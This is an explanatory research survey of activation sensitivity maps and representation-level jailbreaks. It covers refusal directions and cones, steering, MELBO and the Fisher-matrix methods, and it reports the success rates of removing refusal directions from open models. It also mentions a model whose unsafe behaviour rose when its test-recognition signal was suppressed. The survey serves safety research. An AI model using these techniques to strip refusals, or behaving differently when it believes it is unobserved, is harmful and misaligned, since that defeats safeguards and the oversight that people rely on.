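# Activation Sensitivity Maps and Representation-Level Jailbreaks

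## Activations, refusal and the kinds of access an attacker can have

An activation sensitivity map measures how strongly a language model's output responds to changes in its activations, the long lists of numbers the model holds while it processes text. Some changes affect the output far more than others of the same size. In a representation-level jailbreak, an attacker exploits this by changing the activations directly, instead of the wording of a request, so that a model trained to refuse harmful requests answers one. If the changes that affect the output most are also the ones attackers use, a map could show both developers and attackers where safety training is weak.

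### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. These models look up each token in a table and replace it with an embedding, a vector of 2,880 numbers.

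That embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running activation that the model keeps for each token. The larger gpt-oss model then applies 36 layers, and each layer does two jobs. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on each token separately. Neither step overwrites the stream. Each computes a vector and adds it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as a sum:

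activation after the layer = activation before it + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer reads its input from it and writes its result back, which is why tampering with it is so effective. A vector added at layer 10 of a 36-layer model reaches the 26 layers above, and through attention it can also affect every later token. A 20-token prompt produces 720 activations across the 36 layers, and someone could intervene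 at any of them.

Some models now have more than one residual stream. DeepSeek (2026) built its open-weight V4-Pro with four parallel streams per token, which the layers mix as they go. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a small four-stream model, swapped activations between prompts, and found that its predictions depended more on two of the streams than on the other two. A sensitivity map for such a model would have to record the stream as well as the layer and the token.

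### What it means to push along a direction

A direction is a unit vector in activation space, which is a pattern of proportions among the numbers, with total length one. Researchers look for directions rather than meaningful single numbers because the individual coordinates need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues noted that the model would behave the same if the whole residual stream were rotated together with the matrices that read from it and write to it.

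Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 2,880, say (2, 1, 5), and take the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Pushing the activation three units along this direction means adding three times the direction, (1.8, 2.4, 0), which gives (3.8, 3.4, 5). A second operation, projection, removes whatever the activation already contains along the direction. That amount is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2, so subtracting twice the direction gives (0.8, −0.6, 5). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both operations to make models refuse more or less often.

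Now suppose that the rest of the model computed the score of some next token as ten times the first number plus the second, and ignored the third. A push of length one along the first axis would raise the score by 10. The same push along the second axis would raise it by 1, and along the third it would do nothing. A sensitivity map records these differences. Here they can be read directly from the formula, but a real model has dozens of non-linear layers between the push and the output, and the effect depends on the push's length as well as its direction. A normal activation often sits on a plateau, where small pushes barely change the output. Normalisation also matters, because the gpt-oss models rescale the activation before each attention and feed-forward step, so a push of fixed length has less effect when the activation is already long.

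### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, including harmful text, so developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the pretraining data, then used deliberative alignment to teach refusal across a wide range of content. In this method, a model learns to reason about written safety policies before it answers.

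Here, a jailbreak is any intervention, short of retraining the model, that gets it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. This is broader than OpenAI's definition, "adversarial prompts that purposely try to circumvent model refusals", which fits the history of the subject but covers only prompts. The broader definition matters because refusal training may not protect against changes made inside the model. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that current methods mostly teach safe replies to particular inputs and leave the internal representations largely unchanged, so a small internal shift can bring the harmful behaviour back. This is a hypothesis about mechanism that would be hard to settle by testing with prompts alone.

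### Where an attack acts, and what access it needs

A text attack changes only the wording of the prompt. The attacker may translate the request into a rare language, present it as fiction or use a program to search for a string of tokens that works. With any of these methods, each position in the prompt must hold a token from the model's vocabulary.

An attack on embeddings skips the lookup table. The attacker chooses the vectors directly, and the model processes them as if they had come from tokens. These vectors are known as a soft prompt, and they need not match any word. With 2,880 numbers per position, a 20-position soft prompt gives the attacker 57,600 numbers to set freely.

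In an attack on hidden activations, the attacker intervenes later still, leaving the prompt unchanged and altering the residual stream at one or more layers while the model runs. In the version Gu and colleagues study, the attacker adds a vector at a single chosen layer as the model generates its reply. The method is the same as activation steering, which researchers also use for harmless purposes such as changing a model's tone.

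An attacker with only a chat window or a text API can mount only the text attack. Open weights permit all three, as well as fine-tuning. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to bypass its refusals, and that it could not then revoke access. Anyone who can alter a model's activations can usually retrain it too, so representation-level attacks add limited extra danger for open models, though this doesn't affect their value as evidence about safety training.

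Control over another component that feeds vectors into the model falls between these two cases. Many systems pair a language model with an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors that enter the model alongside the token embeddings. An attacker who supplies or can replace the encoder can choose these vectors without changing the language model's weights. A user who can only upload pictures has less control, because the encoder determines which vectors the pixels can produce.

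For a closed model, normally only the developer and any outside evaluators it admits can access hidden activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic steered its own Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. Suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test raised unsafe behaviour, to 8% in one trial.

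Terms for access vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a middle level, where input embeddings and hidden activations are visible, and reserves "white-box" for full access that includes gradients and fine-tuning. A common, coarser split is enough here. White-box access means access to weights and activations, and black-box access means only sending text to the model and receiving text back.

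The access an attacker uses to build an attack can differ from the access they use to deliver it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that access to a model's parameters may be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify them. An attacker can use the gradients of an open model to find an effective string of tokens and then type that string into a closed one. This is a text attack on the closed model, even though the attacker used white-box access to another model to build it. An attacker can deliver a hidden-activation attack this way only if some text has the same effect as changing the activations directly. Mishra and colleagues caution against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same.

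### Attack success rate

Papers on jailbreaks mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answered, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model following a rubric, and the choice of judge can affect the reported rate more than the attack does.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight text attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each, and judged the results in three ways. Translating requests into low-resource languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The success rate was 2.7% when a language model used a rubric to score how specific and convincing the replies were. The rates differed because many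 replies only translated the request back into English. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 did this. Which judge was stricter also depended on the attack. An attack based on nested fiction scored zero under a trained classifier and 37.3% under the rubric.

Rubrics reduce judging errors but do not eliminate them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels. On a set of 330 replies that excluded outright refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had a precision of 64.7%, so people rejected more than a third of the successes it counted. The best of the six, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions, wrongly passed only 3.9% of the failed replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same models. Some of this disagreement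 is error, and some reflects different definitions of success, since a reply can satisfy part of a harmful request. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that measured success rates could drop substantially when three judges had to agree. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, confirming a jailbreak only when at least four of five judge models from different vendors call the reply harmful. The study's stated reason is that a single judge tends to reward replies that begin compliantly and then deliver nothing.

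Attacks on activations make it harder to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. A large enough push to the activations can make the model produce gibberish, and Gu and colleagues report degenerate output when they leave out a step that matches the push to the statistics of normal activations. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so keyword matching would count it as a success.

The number of attempts also matters. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts give about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B each unmodified harmful request 100 times, with no attack, and the rubric judge counted at least one reply as a success for half of the requests. An attacker who can change activations can also get more attempts by trying different layers. When Gu and colleagues pushed Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's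 activations in random directions, the attack worked on 89% of requests for an attacker who could try all 28 layers, but on only 45% for one limited to the single most vulnerable layer.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared and the judge measures those quantities accurately. They exclude attacks that need model weights from their analysis because such attacks require a different setup. A 45% success rate for an activation attack therefore does not show the same danger as a 45% rate for a prompt attack, since the attackers have different kinds of access to the model.

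### Three versions of the question

Whether sensitive directions and attack directions coincide depends on what "sensitive" refers to, and the evidence differs for each meaning.

One version concerns the directions that change the output most overall. This change is usually measured by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the next-token predictions with and without the push. KL divergence does not depend on what the tokens mean. For example, a model responding to a harmful request might assign probability 0.8 to one opening word of a refusal, 0.1 to another refusal opening and 0.1 to a word that begins an answer. If a push swaps the probabilities of the two refusal openings, the KL divergence is about 1.46, although the model is exactly as likely to refuse as before. Changing the three probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 instead makes an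 answer four times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.24.

Another version concerns the directions that change refusal most, which reverses the ranking of the two pushes. This version needs a further condition, because a push might stop a refusal by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, and the model may then give a harmless answer. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) therefore defines "refusal-escape directions" as those that can move the model between refusing and answering while preserving the request's harmful meaning. Some measures fall between overall change and refusal. Gu and colleagues track how unlikely the model's original reply becomes under a push. The original reply to a harmful request is normally a refusal, but rewording that refusal would also raise the measure.

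The remaining version concerns the directions that attacks actually use, which are identified by examining attacks rather than by ranking directions by sensitivity. An attacker's search stops when it finds something that works within its limits, so the result depends on the search method as well as the model. An attack can succeed along a moderately sensitive direction if it moves the activations far enough, while moving them along the most sensitive direction may only change the wording of the refusal.

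## How the sensitivity of activations is measured

There are two main ways to make a sensitivity map. Local methods use derivatives to calculate the effect of an extremely small push to an activation. Finite methods make a larger push, run the rest of the model and record what changes. The two can rank directions differently, which matters because attackers use finite pushes.

### Gradients and Jacobians

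The simplest local map starts with one number that the model computes, for example the score of a word that opens a refusal minus the score of a word that opens an answer. The gradient of this number is a vector that gives its rate of change with each coordinate of the activation. If g is the gradient and v is a direction, a small push of length ε along v changes the number by about

ε (g · v)

so the most effective push is along g itself. In the earlier example, where a score was ten times the first coordinate plus the second, the gradient is (10, 1, 0) everywhere. A real model's gradient differs from one activation to the next. Software obtains it by running the model forwards and then working backwards through the layers, and a single backward pass yields the gradient at every layer and token position.

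A gradient measures the sensitivity of only one quantity, which the researcher chooses. The Jacobian J is more general because it contains the derivatives of every component of the final activation y with respect to an earlier activation h. A small change δh in h changes y by about J δh. Singular value decomposition splits J into pairs of directions, one for the change in h and one for the resulting change in y, and gives each pair a gain called a singular value. If the largest singular value is 8, a change of length 0.1 along the corresponding direction in h moves y by about 0.8, and no other change of that length moves y further.

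Each backward pass gives one row of the full matrix, so a model with activations of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 passes for each prompt. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) instead choose a direction v at the output and compute only vᵀJ, which takes one pass.

### The Fisher matrix

A large movement of the final activation need not change the prediction much. The softmax ignores any shift that raises every token's score equally, and changes among tokens that the model considers nearly impossible hardly count. To measure the change in KL divergence, a map must take the current probabilities into account. If q is the vector of next-token probabilities, diag(q) the matrix with q on its diagonal and W the unembedding matrix, the Fisher information matrix at the final activation is

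H = Wᵀ (diag(q) − qqᵀ) W

The Jacobian carries this matrix back to an earlier layer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove that for a small push δh

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, where G = Jᵀ H J

A small push of a given length therefore changes the prediction most when it is along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. A push of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gives a KL divergence of about ½λε².

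The formula has no first-order term because KL divergence is never negative and is zero when there is no push. It is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues note that the second derivatives of the network also drop out of the formula. First derivatives are therefore enough to find the second-order change in the prediction.

A case with only two possible next tokens shows how the Fisher matrix differs from a gradient. If one token has probability q and a push changes the gap between the two tokens' scores by Δ, the formula reduces to ½q(1 − q)Δ². This is 0.125Δ² at q = 0.5 and about 0.005Δ², or 25 times less, at q = 0.99. A push from refusal towards compliance therefore gets a low value on a Fisher map when the model is almost certain to refuse, although the gradient of the score gap may be as large as when the model is undecided.

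The approximation is accurate for small pushes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 cases across 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

G is also extremely uneven. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 numbers, Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fell more than a millionfold within the first few hundred directions. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the push, a direction with an eigenvalue a million times smaller needs a push a thousand times longer for the same effect. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the sensitivity, was between 2% and 17% of the width, depending on the layer.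 In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% at early and middle layers, or about eight of 4,096 directions. That figure comes from an approximation that kept only 50 directions, because the exact matrix was too large to compute.

Someone steering a model often wants to avoid directions with high sensitivity in this sense. Wang and colleagues looked for pushes that change a verb's inflection while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. The solution multiplies the gradient of the target by the inverse of G, which gives less weight to G's top eigenvectors. At early and middle layers of the two 8B models, the median disturbance from these pushes was 1.8 to 3.6 times smaller than that from each of five standard steering methods. An attacker who wants a fluent answer to a harmful request has a similar reason to avoid directions that disrupt many predictions at once.

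The phrase "for a given length" also poses a problem. Picozzi points out that any invertible linear change of coordinates can leave a model's predictions intact if the later weights compensate for it. Rotations of the residual stream preserve lengths, but some other changes stretch the space. A particular intervention then produces the same KL divergence but has a different length, so a different direction can rank first. The most sensitive direction therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its activations.

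### Finite pushes and activation plateaus

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that, for pushes of ordinary size, the length of a random push correlated only weakly with the resulting change in a model's prediction loss. The effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the push's direction. An estimate from the gradient generally predicted the change better than length did, especially for small pushes and at later layers.

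Finite methods test the effect directly. Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length, so many experiments instead rotate the activation a towards a direction d and keep its length fixed:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here α is the angle, ‖a‖ is the length of the activation and d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. For example, rotating the activation (3, 4, 0) by 30° towards the third axis gives about (2.6, 3.5, 2.5), which also has length 5.

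In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early-layer activations in GPT-2 Small in random directions. For activations from real text, the KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs barely changed until about 40°. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such flat region. Real activations seem to sit on plateaus, where a perturbation has little effect until it reaches the edge.

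Training produces these plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found none in randomly initialised models. The boundaries between plateaus became sharper with more training and in larger models. Activations from dissimilar prompts lay on different plateaus. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed a single boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along the way.

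Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect to the feed-forward steps of GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activation from that of the first text to that of the second. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text, then switched abruptly and stayed close to that of the second. For others, it changed fairly steadily, without plateaus. Each additional layer between the altered activation and the point of measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. Freezing the output of the feed-forward steps removed the plateaus, while freezing attention made little difference. The Jacobians of the feed-forward steps were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary.

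A small-step map can disagree with a large-step one because the derivatives at a normal activation describe the plateau it sits on and may contain little information about where the edge is. Suppose that a push of length s along direction A gives a KL divergence of 0.01s², while a push along direction B gives only 0.001s² until s reaches 5, where the divergence jumps to 3 and stays there. A small-step map shows A as ten times more sensitive than B, but at s = 6 the divergence is 0.36 along A and 3 along B.

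### Measuring where a plateau ends

The most detailed finite measurements come from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They start from superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Because this overlap creates interference, a network that computes with such features has, in theory, to suppress small errors while staying responsive to the features. It should therefore be more sensitive along feature directions than along others.

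Sensitivity was measured by rotating the last token's activation at layer 2 and recording how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. Each curve is based on the median response over 30 five-token snippets of web text.

They then tested mixtures of two directions. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and let φ set the mixture, from 0° for the first direction alone to 90° for the second alone. They fitted the mixture's own plateau-breaking angle α to the equation

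(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

With p = 2 the boundary is an ellipse, and the mixture breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions do once each axis is rescaled. With p above 2 the boundary bulges outwards, so a mixture needs a larger push. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model treats the pure directions as special. They compared six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B:

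| Kind of direction | Construction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference between average activations for prompts with and without a concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Frequently active features from a network trained to split activations into a few parts | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | Search for the push that changes later activations most | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
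| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal component (PCA) | Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Uniform choice from all directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is the strongest. It held in all six models tested, which had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and included versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya. It also held across changes to the layer, token position, threshold and measure of change, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker because their interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps with that of the random differences.

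The effect is also modest. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation increases sin α by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This is an increase of about 5% at p = 2.3, compared with 41% if p were infinite. The researchers think the true value of p is higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

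Local maps that use JᵀJ or the Fisher matrix approximate the response as quadratic, which corresponds to p = 2. A quadratic response can single out at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions. If p is above 2 at the plateau's edge, no such matrix can fully describe sensitivity there.

The exponent does not rank directions by sensitivity, because the equation divides each axis by its own plateau-breaking angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report in a footnote that, measured by KL divergence, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. They therefore abandoned a single threshold for all directions, because it was either too high for some to reach or so low that others crossed it at very small angles. Refusal was one of the 14 two-sided concepts they used for contrastive directions, which also included gender, tense and wealth,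 but they report the exponents by kind of direction and not for each concept.

The researchers also suggest that plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or a tendency to map unusual activations back towards the region that normal activations occupy. Neither explanation would require correction specific to features. In preliminary work, a search for directions with the highest exponent p turned up some that did not behave like features, so a high p alone does not show that a direction is a feature.

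### Searching for sensitive directions with MELBO

The number of possible directions is too large to test one at a time. MELBO, which Mack and Turner (2024) introduced in *Mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors*, uses optimisation to search for sensitive ones. It needs no labels or examples of the desired behaviour, and can work with a single prompt. In its simplest form, the method adds the same vector θ to the residual stream at every token position in an early layer and adjusts it to maximise

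Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

where Zₜ(θ) is the activation of token t at a chosen later layer and R is a fixed length. The search usually ends at a local maximum, so different random starts can give different vectors. To obtain a varied set, the user can require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

The vector that the search finds depends on the length R it is given. With a very small R, the vector approaches the top singular vector of the Jacobian, and with a very large R, the model tends to produce degenerate text. Mack found that in most examples an intermediate R gave fluent replies with noticeably different behaviour, and in some a chat model stopped refusing. Random vectors of the same length usually left the reply unchanged or only reworded it. This fits the plateau account, in which an optimised vector leaves the plateau at a distance where a random one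 is still inside it.

A comment by Mack gives some direct evidence that the finite size matters. Mack examined the leading eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix at θ = 0 in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that they had no interesting effect at any length. For the objective above, these eigenvectors are the singular vectors of the Jacobian. This was an informal check on one prompt, but a follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024), compared the methods more systematically and also got its weakest results from the exact Jacobian. It chooses R by increasing the length of random pushes until their real effect differs from the Jacobian's prediction by a set amount, so the search takes place at a scale where the model's non-linear behaviour matters.

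MELBO rewards changes in later activations regardless of their effect on the output. It can therefore find a perturbation that changes the model's internal state without usefully changing its behaviour, so a person or another program still has to examine the resulting text.

### Random baselines

A direction usually counts as sensitive if it is more sensitive than a random one, and there are several ways to choose a random direction. The simplest is to make every direction equally likely. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so most directions chosen this way are very different from the differences between real activations.

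Heimersheim and Mendel compared pushing a real activation towards another real activation with pushing it towards an artificial one that had matching statistics. A smaller push changed the model's output when the target was real, which they took as evidence that the model is especially sensitive to features.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in this comparison. A push from activation x towards activation y has the direction y − x, so it partly erases x as well as adding y. Lee and Heimersheim replaced this direction with the difference between two other activations, which leaves x out, and repeated the test on about two million tokens. The new pushes had less effect than the old ones, and the gap between real and artificial activations almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in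 the result.

The better baseline also changed a conclusion about sparse autoencoders. These reconstruct activations imperfectly, and earlier work had found that their errors changed the output far more than random pushes of the same length, which seemed pathological. Compared with the better baseline, the errors generally looked ordinary, though this varied by layer. Similarly, all the autoencoder features that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than uniformly random directions, but some had less than the better baseline.

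Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fixed the first flaw by using only the part of each direction perpendicular to the activation, so every rotation by the same angle keeps the same share of the original. Their random-difference directions are also a demanding control because they have the statistics of real activation differences without a shared concept. But sensitivity to individual feature directions varied across texts. In their example with wealth and gender, the feature direction had more effect than random directions for most of the 30 snippets, but at some angles this was true of only 63% of them.

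### What changes from one map to another

A map depends on how many layers lie between the push and the measurement. Plateaus are flatter when there are more, so a small push to an early layer can look harmless even if the same test near the output would show an effect. The Fisher matrix also changes with depth. Wang and colleagues found that it was less uneven in the deep layers of the two 8B models. Compared with early layers, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalues fell by a factor of three in Llama and forty in Qwen. In these deep layers, correcting for the matrix no longer gave a significant advantage in steering.

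Sensitivity also varies from token to token in the prompt. Liu and colleagues score each token by how strongly its input embedding can move the final activation along the top eigenvector of H. When Llama-3.2 translated a line of Dante and reached "world", the score was concentrated on the Italian word "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the score was spread over several source words. Maps made only at the last token, as in most of the plateau experiments, don't show this variation.

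The measured sensitivity for the same prompt can change with the choice of output measure. Liu and colleagues offer three measures, which track the score of one chosen token, the whole output distribution and the model's confidence. For an attack, it matters that KL divergence, unlike a gradient, has no sign. Pushing an activation a small distance along v or −v gives the same KL divergence to second order, although one direction may make refusal more likely and the other less likely.

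Even the sign of a vector's effect can depend on the prompt. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B short texts that linked people to colours and asked about one of the people. Shu added the same vector at the same strength to prompts with two different sets of answer words. The vector favoured the correct person's colour with one set and had the opposite effect with the other, because the later layers responded to it differently.

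Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, reported a similar dependence in larger models. They studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B answered correctly in their original wording but sometimes got wrong after a rewrite meant to preserve the task. A local map predicted these failures poorly in Qwen. An estimate from the gradient at a middle layer scored 0.683, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's original confidence margin alone scored 0.869, and adding the size of the internal change and how much later layers amplified it raised the score to 0.907.

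They then tested whether the direction of the internal change mattered, using Qwen and four orders of the answer options. For each failure, they took the difference between the activations for the original and rewritten questions at one attention step and added it back. This restored the correct answer in 16 of 37 cases. Random directions of the same size succeeded in none of 148 attempts, and directions taken from other questions with the same correct letter succeeded in 10 of 148.

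The direction that mattered depended on the input. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four orders and none did so in all four. Hu and colleagues calculated a new correction for each order, so their experiment does not show whether one fixed vector would have worked for all of them. A refusal direction would be useful to an attacker only if the same vector worked on many different requests, and a map averaged over short pieces of web text cannot show whether it does.

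## The directions that control refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, using averages of activations instead of a sensitivity map. In each model they found a single direction whose removal made the model answer many kinds of harmful requests. Researchers later found other directions that control refusal, and showed that steering vectors made for harmless purposes can accidentally interfere with them.

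### A difference of two averages

The method starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The model reads each one, and the researchers record its activation at a chosen layer, at a token near the end of the prompt. They average the activations within each group and subtract:

r = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, such as topic or length, and leaves whatever separates the two groups. Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

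A difference between averages shows only that the model represents the two groups differently. It might reflect vocabulary that is common in harmful prompts and has no influence on the reply. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran two causal tests. In one, they projected the direction out of the activations at every layer and token position while the model processed a harmful request. The model then answered, which showed that its refusal depended on that component. In the other, they added the vector at a single layer while the model processed a harmless request, and this was enough to make it refuse.

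The name "refusal direction" describes this effect. Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents, which might be the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse or some mixture. The choice of prompts affects what it represents. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a later study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, so the groups differ in the model's behaviour and not only in how people labelled the requests. It still adds and removes the direction to check the result.

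Training may explain why refusal depends so much on one direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 to the first words of the refusals in its training data. When many refusals begin the same way, they push the model's activations in similar directions. Training on more varied openings spread these changes over more dimensions and made refusal harder to remove.

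### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

- a removal loss, which is low when the model without the direction is likely to give a target answer to a harmful request
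- an addition loss, which is low when the model with the direction added is likely to give a target refusal to a harmless request
- a side-effect loss, which is the KL divergence that removing the direction causes on harmless requests

On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimised direction was about as effective a jailbreak as removing the averaged one, and subtracting it was more effective on average. Removing the optimised direction also lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 without the averaged direction and 56.7 without the optimised one. Across the seven models tested, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction.

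Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of refusal directions. They optimised several vectors at right angles to each other and required every combination with non-negative weights to control refusal too. These combinations form a cone. If b₁ and b₂ are two of the vectors, the cone includes 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂, where the b₂ term would counteract the b₁ term.

To measure a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and recorded the attack success rate after removing each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, so five is not a precise count of refusal mechanisms. This decline was faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, whose activation vectors have fewer dimensions and so less room for separate directions.

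Directions at right angles can still interact, because removing one at an early layer changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two such directions also reduced how strongly the other appeared in later activations. They added a loss that penalised this interaction, searched again, and found several directions that barely affected one another and still weakened refusal more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional direction they removed, and removing four or more worked better than removing the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

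This is good evidence that refusal has several separable parts, at least in that model. However, the search partly depended on the older method, because its target answers and refusals came from a model with the averaged direction removed or added. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Several similar directions

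A cone's basis vectors have to be at right angles to each other, but a model's refusal directions may not be. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) dropped this requirement in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*. They used a self-organising map, a grid of points that training spreads over the data so that neighbours on the grid stay close together in the data. They proved that a map with only one point settles arbitrarily close to the average of the data, which makes the older method a special case.

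The map had 16 points, spread over the activations for 4,000 harmful prompts. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gave 16 candidate directions. An automated search then tried sets of two to seven candidates and kept the set whose removal gave the highest attack success rate on validation prompts. The table gives results on 159 separate requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using the best set size for each model.

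| Model | Nothing removed | Averaged direction | One gradient-found direction | Several map directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 45.6% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
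| Mistral-7B with a representation-based defence | 0% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.8% |

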